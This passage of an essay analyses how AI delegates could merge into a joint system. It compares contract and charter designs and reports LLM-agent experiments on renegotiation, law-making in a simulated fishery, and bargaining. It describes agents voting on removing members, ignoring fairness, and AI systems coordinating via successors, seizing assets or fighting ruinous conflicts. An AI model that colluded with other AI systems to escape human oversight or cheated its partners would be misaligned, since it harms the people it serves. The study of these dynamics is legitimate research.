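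Both contracts let the buyer purchase the product for 15 units after seeing whether the seller has adapted it. Under the strict contract, no sale can follow if the buyer declines. The buyer will pay 15 only for an adapted product, so a seller who spends 8 units adapting it earns 7. Under the renegotiable contract, the buyer can decline and offer a lower price. Since the seller cannot recover the 8 units, it will accept almost any price.

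Sellers adapted the product in all 288 games with the strict contract and in none of the 288 with the renegotiable one. When Yao and colleagues asked buyers separately what they would offer for an adapted product, none offered more than 1 unit. Removing the instruction to maximise profit did not change the sellers' choices. In an earlier experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz, 67 percent of human sellers invested under the renegotiable contract, compared with 42 percent without a contract.

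In 48 games, Yao and colleagues set the price so low that the buyer would purchase even an unadapted product, and no seller adapted it, so the agents were not simply repeating a textbook answer. But each game was played only once, and delegates who will meet again have a reputation to protect. The result is still a reason not to assume that fairness and fear of rebuke will restrain AI delegates as they do people.

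A system that carries out any deal both sides accept would carry out the low price too. The sellers foresee this, so each pair loses the 4 units that adapting would have added after its cost. A system that refuses new deals saves those units, but it can block a useful sale. Suppose adapting the product sometimes fails through nobody's fault, leaving it worth 10. The buyer won't pay 15, so no sale takes place. If f is the chance of failure, the strict contract produces on average

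22 × (1 − f) − 8 units,

while the renegotiable contract always produces 10, because the seller never adapts. The strict contract is better only if f is below about 18 percent.

### Between obeying and refusing

One compromise is to make important rules harder to change than others. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) proposes this for AI agents that help run buildings. Amending the constitution would require a more demanding procedure than changing ordinary rules, and mechanisms separate from the agents would enforce the constitution.

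Voting rules cannot provide that procedure in a merger, because no voting threshold is higher than unanimity. The system would have to require something besides consent, such as a delay or evidence of a mistake. It could also check whether the founders would have wanted to allow the change when they signed. In the product example, they would have allowed a lower price after an accidental failure but not after successful work, because a seller who expects a lower price after succeeding won't do the work.

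To apply this test, the system has to determine whether the seller tried and failed or never tried. It may have more evidence than a court would, since it holds both founders' records. But if it can reliably tell the difference, the founders could write the condition into the original contract. The test is therefore most useful for events nobody foresaw, where the system has to guess what the founders would have wanted.

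Founders might also have to justify an amendment. In the *Internal vs. External* (2026) experiment, AI agents periodically review their society's rules in light of its performance and explain why a proposed change would improve the results. Founders who just want to escape a penalty could invent an explanation, so someone would have to judge whether it was true.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) studies a setting closer to a merger whose members keep a say. Five AI agents share a simulated fishery for up to 12 rounds. They propose laws written as short computer programs, test them and vote on them. Laws that win a majority take effect automatically and stay in force in later rounds. Rehm ran the game 40 times under each condition, with eight models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3.

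When fish were plentiful, 75 percent of groups with the power to make laws survived without anyone starving, compared with 52.5 percent of groups without it. That difference is not statistically significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons. When the lake could no longer feed all five agents, the share was 2.5 percent with the power to make laws and 0 percent without it.

Some groups could have survived by removing a member early. Agents often proposed this, but they passed only 1.6 percent of the proposals whose preview named the member who would go. Rehm then showed voters different versions of one such law. Approval was 8 percent when the preview named the member to be removed and 55 percent when the removal would happen only in a future crisis. Similarly, founders can agree on a division more easily before they know who will lose by it.

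A shared treasury worked better than exile. When Rehm gave the groups a treasury of 100 units, 27.5 percent of them survived without starvation, and most of those kept all five members. A merged system that holds a reserve could compensate whoever loses from a necessary change. However, the votes are weak evidence about what AI delegates value, because adding a single sentence could move agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5 to 91 percent.

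### Four charters compared

The table applies the three tests to four possible charters. The least-change charter follows the updating rule for outside options.

| Charter | Renegotiation-proof? | Time-consistent? | Self-enforcing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, no founder in control | Yes, because no rewrite is available | Yes, if the weights allow for differences in beliefs and patience | Only while no founder could do better by leaving |
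| Fixed weights, unanimous override | The division usually survives, but wasteful penalties don't | Yes, on the same condition | No, though the founders can agree on new terms to keep someone in |
| Nash rule reapplied each period | Each period's division survives, but both founders may prefer a longer plan | Not if the disagreement point changes unexpectedly | Usually, if the rule gives each founder at least its outside option |
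| Long-term agreement with least-change adjustments | Yes, if its threats waste nothing | Yes, if the founders carry the current weights forward | Yes, while some division can keep everyone in |

**Fixed weights without control** require the most from the founders at the start. They must describe their values correctly and either share beliefs and patience or build the differences into the weights. Nobody has to be patient afterwards, because the system carries out the agreement. But if A can later get 60 units outside, the system will still offer 50, so A will leave.

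**A unanimous override** can repair some of these mistakes. If Alice and Bob's robot had equal fixed weights and always halved the cake, both would order it, before seeing the colour, to adopt their bet instead. Critch and Russell suggest that adjustable weights could also let founders share information in return for a higher weight.

The override does the most harm when founders still make contributions that their partners cannot see. Motivating those contributions may require penalties or risky bonuses that everyone later wants to cancel. Founders who have handed over everything at the start need fewer such incentives.

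The Nash rule requires the founders to agree, every period, on what each would get without a deal (their outside option). If they disagree, the talks can stall. Patience does not make the rule consistent over time, and it gives founders more reason to spend on improving their outside options. Even a rule that matches each period's outside options may fail if a founder can seize assets and expects to become much weaker soon.

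**Least-change adjustments** rely on outside options that the founders can verify. Otherwise, A could invent an offer of 60. The simple form of the rule also assumes that the founders have the same discount factor and agree on how likely future offers are. If they differ, the weights also have to shift with time and evidence.

These differences shrink if nobody can leave and the old plan stays in force during every dispute. An initial 50–50 division is then the disagreement point, and the Nash rule returns the same division unless the founders find a better plan. The least-change rule never has to adjust anything. A merger that prevents anyone from leaving can therefore make even a continuing bargain stable, provided that no delegate can stop the system.

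### Will AIs find it easy to merge?

People who expect AIs to merge easily usually separate the problem of choosing a division from the problem of preventing cheating. They think jointly building a successor solves the second problem, because the successor holds all the resources and has no reason to cheat. AIs don't need explicit utility functions to do this, as long as they can build a successor whose values are a compromise. Developers can also search a much wider range of minds than evolution produced, and competition will favour the ones that coordinate well. Dai concludes that such AIs would have little use for laws to keep the peace among themselves.

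Critics doubt that AIs will gain this ability all at once, since today's AIs cannot merge and coordination may improve in small steps. Code that can copy itself and hide may be harder to punish than a person. AIs could also differ more from each other than humans do, so they may find each other harder to predict. Even AIs that faithfully serve their developers could end up in a ruinous conflict if each demands too much on its developer's behalf.

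Enforcing a settlement and agreeing on the division are also harder to separate than the optimists suggest. Suppose A would have a 90 percent chance of winning a war against B, and both know it. They could avoid the damage by rolling a ten-sided die that gives A the same odds. But if nothing binds A, it can still start the war after losing the roll. B's chance of defeat then rises from 90 to 99 percent, so B will refuse to roll. They need the enforcer before they can settle the division, but they can't build it without first agreeing on some terms.

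The experiments with pairs of agents mostly support the view that enforcement is the harder part. Agents in Sajja and Zimmermann's study agreed on a contract in 159 of 162 negotiations, although about 15 percent of the contracts left at least one side worse off than no deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Yao et al., 2026) reports that agents with different degrees of patience, exchanging offers over a supply contract, also usually agree but take longer than theory predicts. Sarker's groups of five often failed to agree, so a merger of many founders may break down over the division even if two founders could have settled it.

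All these agents negotiated over stakes set by someone else, and most could see the rules that governed them. Founders of a powerful merged system would negotiate over the rules themselves, and they would have private information about their own strength.
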